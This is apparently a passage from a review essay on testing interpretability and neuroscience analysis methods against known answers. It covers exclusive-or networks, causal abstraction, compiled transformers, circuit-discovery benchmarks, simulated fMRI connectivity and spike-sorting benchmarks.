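The networks in these tests always gave the same response to the same input, but brains are noisy, and noise can drown out a weak signal. Suppose that each unit in the worked example has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the next layer reads each feature as +1 or −1 from the sign of its unit's activity. It will misread *a* about 0.1 per cent of the time and *b* about 16 per cent of the time. An analysis that favours *a* would then reflect a real difference in reliability.

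However, the next layer's accuracy in decoding a feature depends on the size of the feature's signal relative to the noise, not to other signals. If the noise is a tenth as large, the next layer can decode both features with almost no errors, but *a* still has nine times the variance of *b*. A brain can also make a weak signal reliable by repeating it. Averaging nine cells that each carry *b* with independent noise cuts the error from 16 per cent to 0.1 per cent, even though *b* remains weak in each cell. Experimenters can estimate the noise by presenting the same stimulus many times, and then judge each feature by how reliably the whole population distinguishes its values.

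Variance also affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained a classifier on their network's activity to predict a new label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifier relied more on the easy one. In the worked example, a simple learner whose weights all start at zero would initially learn *a* nine times as fast as *b*, because the stronger signal both changes its weight more and affects the output more.

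A network that has to work despite noise might learn to strengthen its weak features. The closest thing to a test of this is dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. With some training algorithms, moderate dropout eventually gave the hard feature slightly more variance than the easy one. With others, the easy feature still dominated, and in transformers trained on letter sequences the biases stayed much the same. This kind of noise therefore doesn't reliably make a feature's variance match its importance.

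## Interpretability methods on small networks with a known algorithm

Researchers who tested for representation bias knew what their networks computed but not how they computed it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the steps of a trained network's computation, as a procedure people can follow, and to find the units that carry out each step.

The main evidence for a proposed procedure comes from changing an activity inside the network. If the procedure is right, it should predict what happens to the output. A common test is an interchange intervention:

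1. Run the network on one input (the source) and record the activity of the unit under test.
2. Run it on another input (the base), but replace that unit's activity with the recorded value.
3. Make the same replacement in the matching step of the proposed procedure.
4. Check whether the network and the procedure give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after corresponding interventions. Unlike an ablation, which may force a unit to an activity it never normally has, an interchange intervention uses only activities that the unit has for some real input, although the combination with the other units' activities may be new.

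### Two procedures for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. The subtracting and adding networks in the previous section compute it by different procedures:

subtracting: (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

adding: (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

Both procedures give the same output for all four inputs, so nobody can tell them apart from outside. Interchange interventions can separate them. In this table, the "first step" is *a* OR *b* in the subtracting procedure and *a* AND NOT *b* in the adding one:

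| Base | Source | Replaced | Subtracting | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | first step | 1 AND NOT 0 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | first step | 1 AND NOT 0 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | both steps | 1 AND NOT 1 = 0 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |

Neither step of the adding procedure distinguishes 0, 0 from 1, 1. If replacing a single unit's activity in the top row changes the output to 1, the network can't be using the adding procedure. The experimenter learns nothing from replacing both steps at once, because that turns the base into the source.

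A wrong explanation can still pass many of these tests. Suppose an experimenter mistakes the "at least one" unit of a subtracting network for an "only *a*" unit. The four inputs form 16 pairs of base and source, and the experimenter's predictions are correct for 10 of them, an accuracy of 0.63.

Sometimes no such intervention rules out either procedure. Consider a network whose first layer has three units, for "only *a*", "only *b*" and "both". Its next layer computes

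at least one = only *a* OR only *b* OR both

still both = both AND NOT (only *a* OR only *b*)

and the output is "at least one" AND NOT "still both". Interventions on the later layer fit the subtracting procedure perfectly. But the two formulas together simplify to "only *a*" OR "only *b*", whatever the value of "both", so interventions on those two units fit the adding procedure perfectly as well. An experimenter who tests only one of the procedures gets a perfect score and has no reason to look for the other. Each procedure correctly describes part of this network, and the mistake would be to report either as the whole explanation.

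### Listing every explanation

Identifiability means that only one explanation fits the available evidence. Nobody can check this for a large network, because it has too many possible explanations to list. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, and it computed exclusive-or perfectly.

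Researchers who study larger networks often look first for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that gives the right outputs on its own. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in a small network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit the unit's activity for every input. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

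Other researchers start with a procedure and use interchange interventions to look for units that carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried two procedures on the same network. Both passed with perfect accuracy, and there were 159 different ways of assigning their steps to units.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. If six connections don't affect the output, an experimenter can include or leave out each one, which turns one working circuit into 2⁶ = 64.

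Many of the readings also depend on the threshold the experimenter chooses to separate "on" from "off". Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another exclusive-or network. One unit in the circuit is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. The unit is read as "not both" if the threshold is −0.003 and as "neither" if it is 0.321.

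Other readings in the list differ only for combinations of activity that never occur. The circuit's last unit receives two signals, *x* and *y*. In one reading, this unit computes NOT *x*, and in another it computes *y* AND NOT *x*. The two readings differ only when both signals are 0, which none of the four inputs produces. An experimenter could create that case by taking *x* from the input 1, 0 and *y* from the input 1, 1, and then check whether the output is 1 or 0. The criterion for readings doesn't require this test, so some explanations that meet it could be ruled out with one more intervention.

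The interventions were much more selective. When Méloux and colleagues used them to test 56 formulas for exclusive-or on that second network, only four passed. All four compute the answer from "at least one" and "both" or their opposites, so the test seems to have ruled out the adding procedure. Two of them are the same by a rule of logic, since "at least one and not both" is equivalent to "not (both or neither)". The location was still ambiguous, because either of two units could serve as "at least one".

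### What changed the counts

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks while varying how they built and trained them:

| Change | Effect on the number of explanations |
|---|---|
| from 2 to 5 units per layer | median rose from 38 to 910,000 readings, and from 8 to 3,700 assignments of steps |
| more logic gates for one network to compute | fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that |
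| training to a much smaller error | slightly fewer procedures passed |
| noise added to the training inputs | average number of circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000 |

In the experiment on size, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of steps to units, and none had exactly one interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

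Training on several gates probably makes explanations less ambiguous because the network has fewer spare units for each gate. Large language models have many more units than these networks but also do many more tasks, so it is hard to guess from these results whether explanations of them would be more or less ambiguous.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, so a larger network can have the same ambiguity, although the part they searched was tiny.

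### When the map does the computing

A network may spread one step of a procedure over many units, so that no single unit matches it. In that case, researchers train a map from a layer's activity to a code with a separate part for each step. They replace the part for one step, translate the code back into activity and let the network continue. If these replacements have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the procedure, the procedure counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

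Most researchers allow only linear maps, which compute each entry of the code as a weighted sum of activities, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any procedure for a task matches any network that performs the task. The main further assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, that some activity in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order.

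Exclusive-or shows how a map can achieve this. Suppose a layer has a different pattern of activity for each of the four inputs, and the experimenter is testing the adding procedure. Starting from the base input 0, 0, the experimenter replaces "only *a*" with its value for 1, 0, so the procedure predicts an output of 1. If the map translates the altered code into the pattern for the input 1, 0, the network will output 1. If the altered code never occurs naturally, such as "only *a*" and "only *b*" together, the map can translate it into some other pattern that produces a 1. A different map would make the subtracting procedure fit equally well. These fits require little of the network except that it keep the inputs apart and be able to produce both outputs.

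The proof doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested those by experiment. They used language models of several sizes and sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The proposed procedure's one intermediate step recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible map, even models with random weights matched the procedure with 100 per cent accuracy. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task in training.

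The maps did much worse on names that were not in their own training data, which showed that they had partly memorised the names. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is another useful check. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is no evidence that the network learned the procedure.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps, but they can't justify the intuition formally. Some linear maps were more accurate than the network itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. Evidence also suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly, which linear maps could miss.

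The choice of map also affected where a step seemed to happen. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps recovered the result of each comparison well from the early layers but much less well from the third. This difference disappeared with flexible maps. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer held the results, when the results may only have been in a different format.

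However, a perfect map is not always easy to find. For one unhelpful procedure, which copied the first input and did everything else in a single step, even the flexible maps stayed at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps not being powerful enough.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Méloux and Sutter showed that several explanations passed a test, but they had no independent record of the procedure each trained network used. Researchers can get such a record by writing the procedure first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer.

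The programs use two kinds of operation, one that works on each position in a text separately and one that moves information between positions. These correspond to the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Tracr turns each operation into a block of weights from a hand-designed library and arranges the blocks in layers. It gives every variable its own place in the residual stream, the shared memory that all the layers read from and write to.

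One of the example programs computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, so "xacx" becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. Because the location of every variable is known, a researcher can check an interpretability method's answer against it.

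Researchers have tested Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) on small networks with a known algorithm. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC treats the network as a graph and works backwards from the output, removing connections that the task doesn't need. To test a connection, it replaces the activity that the connection carries and measures how much the output changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that ACDC fully recovered the circuits of toy models when it replaced activity with zeros. Lindner and colleagues say that ACDC's developers successfully used Tracr to evaluate it.

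The smoke alarm from the first section shows why the choice of replacement values matters. Suppose we apply a simple version of ACDC to the alarm while both detectors react to smoke. If it replaces values with zeros, it removes detector *a*, because the bell still rings, and must then keep *b* and the power supply. If it uses values recorded without smoke, it also removes the power supply, because the power is on with or without smoke. Both versions leave out whichever working detector they test first.

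### Compiled weights and trained weights

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. In a compiled network, most weights and activities are zero and each variable has its own place, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping combinations of units. A method could therefore succeed on a compiled network because of this separation. Lindner and colleagues themselves call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar, not a full validation.

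Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They could reduce the letter-counting network from 14 dimensions to six without hurting its performance. But a network that sorted numbers worked differently after compression. The original stored each number's target position using a separate signal for each possible position, so position 3 of 4 would be 0, 0, 1, 0. The compressed network seems to have stored the position as a single quantity instead. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the program it was compiled from no longer described it exactly, so they lost some of the ground truth they had compiled it to get.

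Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to follow a known procedure. During training, they rewarded a network when interchange interventions on chosen parts had the effects expected from the procedure. They also penalised it if changing any other part affected the output. Without this penalty, a network could get every answer right while relying partly on components outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

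They compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which parts of the network it can switch off, although earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand had not shown which was better. Another method, which estimates each connection's effect from averaged gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes), did about as well as ACDC.

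The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. Gradients were very small, which may have put some competing methods at a disadvantage. The known circuits also depend on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activities with zeros, parts outside the circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

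Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on their small networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That is plausible if the method fails because it can't handle a circuit's structure, but less so if it fails because of unusually small gradients, which a larger model may not have.

### What interpretability researchers take from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced many of these problems before interpretability researchers did. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this history to distinguish claims that researchers often conflate.

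A system can contain information that it doesn't use. Experimenters can read the category of an object from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode facts about grammar that their task doesn't require. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to change the information and check whether later computations change as expected.

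Even a successful intervention may show only that a part matters, without showing what it does. For example, disabling certain transistors in the 6502 processor stopped only one game. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs areas that receive signals from the region, so its immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Removing part of a language model can instead understate that part's contribution, because later parts may act as backups.

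To identify a part's role, researchers need to say what operation they think it performs and then find an intervention for which a rival account predicts a different result. The exclusive-or table shows such an intervention for the rival accounts "at least one" and "only *a*".

Intervening on several parts at once can show how they depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in both halves of a motor area predicts what the animal will do. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to respond. This suggests that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one half alone could not have shown.

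Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same when the details change. For example, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different individual features, but the combinations of units that those features span can be much more stable. The same approach could make Méloux's long lists more useful. The four formulas that passed in the second exclusive-or network differ in their details, but all include the steps "at least one" and "both", so a researcher could report those two steps with more confidence than any complete formula.

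These recommendations are based on examples from brains and networks that nobody fully understands. Compiled networks would be a good place to test whether researchers who follow the recommendations recover the right procedure more often.

### Living with several explanations

Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. On the pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

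The same view has come up in a dispute about interventions that may work through "dormant pathways", parts of a network that play no role in its normal behaviour. Critics say that explanations based on such interventions misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders reply that researchers can still use the explanations to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour.

The pragmatic reply works well for the exclusive-or network that fits both procedures. To make the network output 1 for the input 1, 1 as well, someone can use the subtracting explanation and silence "still both". To make it respond only to *b*, they can use the adding explanation and silence "only *a*". Both changes have the intended effect, so nobody needs to choose between the explanations.

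In an ordinary subtracting network, the adding explanation predicts every output correctly but doesn't help control the network, because there is no "only *a*" unit to silence. A pragmatic standard therefore has to specify which changes an explanation should predict, and for which inputs. Sutter's flexible maps would meet a standard that covered only familiar names, but not one that also included new names.

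## How simulated recordings and graded tests check a method before use

Most of the studies so far tested methods that researchers had used for years. In brain imaging and single-cell recording, many researchers now test a method on data with known answers before relying on it.

### Simulated brain scans

Functional MRI tracks the activity of brain regions through changes in blood oxygen. Smith and colleagues (2011) simulated such scans for networks whose connections they had chosen, and compared many methods for recovering those connections. Their first four networks had 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions. *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity* notes that these four had no confounding signals. The largest had ten subnetworks of five regions each, and its data covered 50 simulated people.

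The review *Functional Neuroimaging in Traumatic Brain Injury* summarises the results. Methods based on correlation recovered the simulated connections well. Methods that used time lags, including Granger causality, did poorly, and so did methods that tried to find the direction of a connection.

The blood's slow response probably explains much of the trouble with time lags. Suppose region A drives region B with a delay of 0.05 seconds. If the blood signal peaks 5 seconds after activity in A but only 4.5 seconds after activity in B, then B's signal peaks 0.45 seconds before A's. A method that relies on timing will therefore indicate, wrongly, that B drives A.

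The best method in 2011 for identifying which way a connection runs was Patel's τ, which ignores the order of the measurements. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* later compared it with a new method on the 50-region network. On a score for ranking true connections above false ones, where guessing gives 0.5, the new method reached 0.95 and Patel's τ reached 0.55. This may not contradict the earlier result, because the later score seems to cover both finding connections and identifying their direction, and a method can be good at identifying direction but bad at finding connections.

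Other follow-up studies made the task easier or harder. *Initial Validation* gave all five methods it compared the information that connections run in only one direction, which nobody could assume about a brain. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (2019) made the task harder. It used Smith's simulator to build networks with feedback, including some in which two regions drive each other, and four networks based on measured wiring in macaques. It also tuned every method on data separate from the test data. Because any simulator's realism is open to question, it ran its two new methods on real scans too.

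### When most pairs have no connection

A method can get a high score of this kind and still report many false connections, as the results from the 6502 showed. Fifty regions form 1,225 pairs, but only 100 of those pairs lie within one of the ten subnetworks. If all the connections are inside subnetworks, at least 1,125 pairs, or about 92 per cent, are unconnected.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs have a connection, and that a method finds 90 per cent of the real connections and wrongly reports one for 5 per cent of the other 950 pairs. On average, it will report 45 real connections and 47.5 false ones, so only about 49 per cent of its reports will be correct. Its ranking score would be about 0.93.

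In general,

share of reports that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of pairs with a connection, *s* is the share of real connections that the method finds, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. With *s* at 90 per cent, the formula gives:

| Pairs with a connection | Real reports, 5% false alarms | Real reports, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
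| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |

A benchmark on a small, densely connected network can therefore make a method look far more trustworthy than it will be on a large, sparse one. Five regions form only ten pairs, and if half of those pairs are connected, 95 per cent of the connections the method reports will be real. When connections are rare, about half of the connections reported by the same method, with the same two error rates, will be false.

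The formula also shows that false alarms matter more than missed connections when real connections are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of possible connections are real, and a method finds 90 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Then 49 per cent of the connections it reports are real. Finding every real connection would raise that share only to 51 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent.

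### Sorting spikes into cells

An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from several nearby cells at once. Before anyone can draw a cell's tuning curve or infer wiring, software called a spike sorter must assign each spike to the cell that produced it. Most sorters detect the spikes, group those with similar shapes, and average each group into a template. They then search the recording again for each template and subtract every match, which can reveal a second spike that overlapped the first.

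Researchers have several ways of getting known answers for this task:

| Test data | What researchers know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| paired recordings | the spikes of one cell, from a second electrode in or beside it | very few cells |
| full simulations | every spike of every cell | invented spike shapes and noise |
| hybrid recordings | spikes that researchers added to a real recording | the other cells remain unknown |
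| recordings sorted by people | a human expert's judgement | the expert may be wrong |

For *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) collected 650 recordings with about 35,000 known cells and ran ten sorters on them. No sorter was best on every kind of recording.

A more recent benchmark used hybrid recordings. For *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) added 4,800 artificial cells to real recordings from mice and compared two versions of Kilosort, the most widely used sorter for the probes they tested. They scored each cell by

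accuracy = correct spikes / (correct + missed + false spikes)

If a cell fires 1,000 times and the sorter reports 900 spikes, 850 of them correctly, the accuracy is 850 / (850 + 150 + 50), or 81 per cent.

Kilosort4 matched 3,652 of the added cells (76 per cent) with an accuracy of at least 20 per cent, while the older Kilosort2.5 matched 3,046 (63 per cent). That threshold is low enough that a sorter can reach it while missing two thirds of a cell's spikes and wrongly including the same number from elsewhere. The counts are good evidence that Kilosort4 finds more cells, but not that 76 per cent of the cells are fit for analysis.

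### Finding the step that fails

The newest benchmark tests each step of a spike sorter separately. In *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (2026), Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues simulated half-hour recordings of 500 cells on a probe with 384 channels. They gave four grouping methods the exact times of all the spikes, so any errors had to come from the grouping. The best method recovered only 420 of the 500 cells. It mostly missed cells with weak signals, rather than cells that seldom fired.

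Garcia and colleagues then simulated the same cells and spikes with the probe slowly moving relative to the brain, as real probes do. Software estimated the movement and adjusted the recording to compensate, but every sorter still did much worse than on the recording without movement.

To find out why, they gave one template-matching method the true shape of each cell's spikes at every position of the probe. This test can't be run on a real brain, because nobody knows the true shapes. The method did better than with the usual corrections, though not as well as on the still recording. Software can estimate the movement accurately, so much of the remaining damage comes from adjusting the recording to compensate, which blurs the signals. Garcia and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to keep the probe as still as possible, and to leave the correction off if the estimated movement is below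 10 micrometres.

### Methods that win on their own data

Garcia and colleagues combined the best method for each step into a new sorter, Lupin, which outperformed Kilosort4 on their simulated recordings. Two years earlier, Kilosort4 had performed best on recordings from a simulator built by its own developers. In *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) reported that it found 80 to 90 per cent of the cells in simulated recordings with probe movement, compared with about 50 per cent for the best sorter from another team.

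Neither team necessarily did anything wrong. Developers who choose each part of a sorter by its score on one simulator will get a sorter suited to that simulator, and Garcia and colleagues say that Lupin's win was somewhat expected. Lupin also did well on simulated probes of other shapes, but those simulations generated spikes and noise by the same rules. On real recordings, Lupin found about as many good cells as Kilosort4, as judged by automatic quality checks. Some of those checks were based on recordings that Kilosort4 had sorted, which may have given it an advantage.

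The two teams' results also leave unresolved whether the false cells Kilosort reports in simulations come from the sorter itself or from unrealistic spike shapes. Pachitariu and colleagues say that Kilosort reported many nonexistent cells in earlier simulations because the simulated spike shapes were unlike those of real neurons. Garcia and colleagues again found many false cells with Kilosort4, using simulated spikes whose shapes came from a fairly simple formula. Paired and hybrid recordings can't easily settle the question, because a reported cell that matches none of the known ones may be a real cell in the background. Only a full simulation allows an exact count of false cells, but that count may not apply to real recordings if the simulated spike shapes are unrealistic.

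The same design error is easy to make when testing methods that infer connections. *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* used partial correlations both to generate its simulated data and in some of the methods it tested on those data. The paper's justification is that, in network theory, partial correlations define the connections between Gaussian signals. That is a good reason to expect partial correlation to work if brain signals fit the theory, but the test can't show whether they do.

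In the strong three-cell chain, a little measurement noise caused partial correlation to produce a false connection. The method would have scored perfectly on a benchmark without that noise.

### Making the test fair

One remedy is to generate the data with a process that differs from the method's assumptions, as Das and Fiete did with their rings of cells. If the method still works, its success doesn't depend on the data matching those assumptions exactly. The mismatch should resemble one that researchers expect in real data, because almost any method will fail if the mismatch is large enough.

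Simulated noise can also be too simple. Garcia and colleagues used random noise with a bell-curve distribution, which they acknowledge is simpler than real noise. Pachitariu and colleagues added faint spikes from hundreds of cells too weak to separate. Hybrid recordings avoid the problem by using a real background, but the added spikes can still be too simple. Buccino and colleagues gave their artificial cells random firing times and built the spikes from average shapes, but real cells often fire in rapid bursts, during which their spikes change shape.

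In *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026) made paired recordings in awake mice and concluded that the usual benchmarks probably overestimate spike-sorting accuracy in the awake brain. Missed spikes were concentrated where a burst overlapped with other spikes, and about half of the false spikes probably came from overlaps that the sorter had resolved wrongly.

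Such errors can make unconnected cells look connected. If two independent cells fire together 100 times by chance and the sorter misses one of the two spikes 40 of those times, the cells will seem to fire together only 60 times. An experimenter could easily conclude that one inhibits the other. If each cell fired 10,000 times, the missed spikes would barely lower an average accuracy score.

A fair test also includes data with no effect to find. For example, a researcher could pair a signal from one resting person's brain with a signal from another's. A method with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent should report about 50 connections among 1,000 such pairs. If it reports 200, its real false-alarm rate is 20 per cent. In a brain where 5 per cent of signal pairs are connected, only 19 per cent of the connections it reported would then be real, even if it found 90 per cent of the true ones.

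Finally, the test needs a positive control, a case that the method should pass. The microprocessor study lacked one. *A Bayesian Time-Varying Psychophysiological Interaction Model* (2025) includes both kinds of check in a simulation of 15 brain regions. Some pairs of regions are never connected, some have a constant connection, and others have one that changes over time or with the task. The paper's new method can represent changing connections, while the standard method can only approximate them, so better results on those pairs are weak evidence of which method suits real brains. The constant pairs are a fairer comparison because the standard method should handle them.

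### Grading tools on trained networks

Someone has to choose the right answer before building a simulator. Lindsay's proposal to use trained networks avoids this, because further experiments on the network take the place of a known answer. The outcome gets one of four grades:

1. The tool gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. The result offers some intuition but is too vague to suggest an experiment.
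3. The result is clear enough to suggest an experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the hypothesis.

In Lindsay's example, a researcher studies a network that recognises handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. The researcher uses demixed principal component analysis to look for separate patterns of activity for the digit and for the type of noise. If the patterns stay mixed, the test is inconclusive. If they separate, the researcher removes the noise patterns from the network's activity and checks whether the network recognises digits better, as the hypothesis predicts.

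The paper also has a table grading three tools on four networks. Lindsay describes no experiments behind the grades, so the table shows how researchers could report results but is not evidence about the tools.

### Is it better not to know the answer?

Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how a trained network works, partly because researchers then can't steer the analysis towards a known answer. Simple, hand-made test data also tend to contain the kinds of mechanism people already expect, so methods developed on them may find only those. And because researchers can record every part of a trained network, they can't attribute a failed explanation to an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's mood.

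But without a known answer, a confirmed prediction may come from a false explanation. In the exclusive-or example, a wrong label for one unit still correctly predicted the results of 10 of 16 interventions, so a researcher who tried only one or two of those 10 would give the label the highest grade. Hu and colleagues advise choosing interventions for which rival explanations predict different results, which would reduce this risk.

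A correct analysis can also fail Lindsay's test. Suppose the digit network bases its answer on

digit signal + *c* × noise signal

If training has reduced *c* to zero, the noise signal no longer affects the network, so removing it would not produce the predicted improvement, even though the analysis had correctly separated the two signals. The prediction is reasonable only for a network that the noise still disturbs.

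The order of the grades is also questionable. A tool that produces a clear but false explanation gets a higher grade than one that produces nothing, because its result gives researchers an experiment to run. This makes sense if researchers always run the experiment, but in animals they often can't, and then a convincing false explanation does more harm than no result. A tool's record should therefore include how often its clear results turned out to be wrong.

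Lindsay acknowledges that the grading involves subjective decisions. To limit them, researchers should choose the tools and networks in advance and report every outcome, including the failures that normally go unpublished.

Lindsay and David Bau argued for such tests again in 2023. They wrote in their abstract, quoted in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, that applying neuroscience's methods to artificial networks would provide "a much-needed test" of those methods. The Transmitter reports that Lindsay has since proposed merging the study of brains and artificial networks into one field, "neural systems understanding", and thinks neuroscience would benefit most.

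Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. Han and colleagues tested similarity scores, but on networks whose architecture they knew. Lampinen and colleagues came closer to the grading scheme. They confirmed each feature's role by changing the network's activity, which would earn the highest grade, though they too knew which features the network computed.

None of these studies grades a range of tools on a range of networks, as would be needed for Lindsay's table. Before anyone attempts this, researchers could test the grades themselves on known systems. The networks that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a chosen procedure would be suitable. One group could analyse the networks without knowing the procedures and grade its own hypotheses, and a second group could then count how many of the "confirmed" hypotheses were false.
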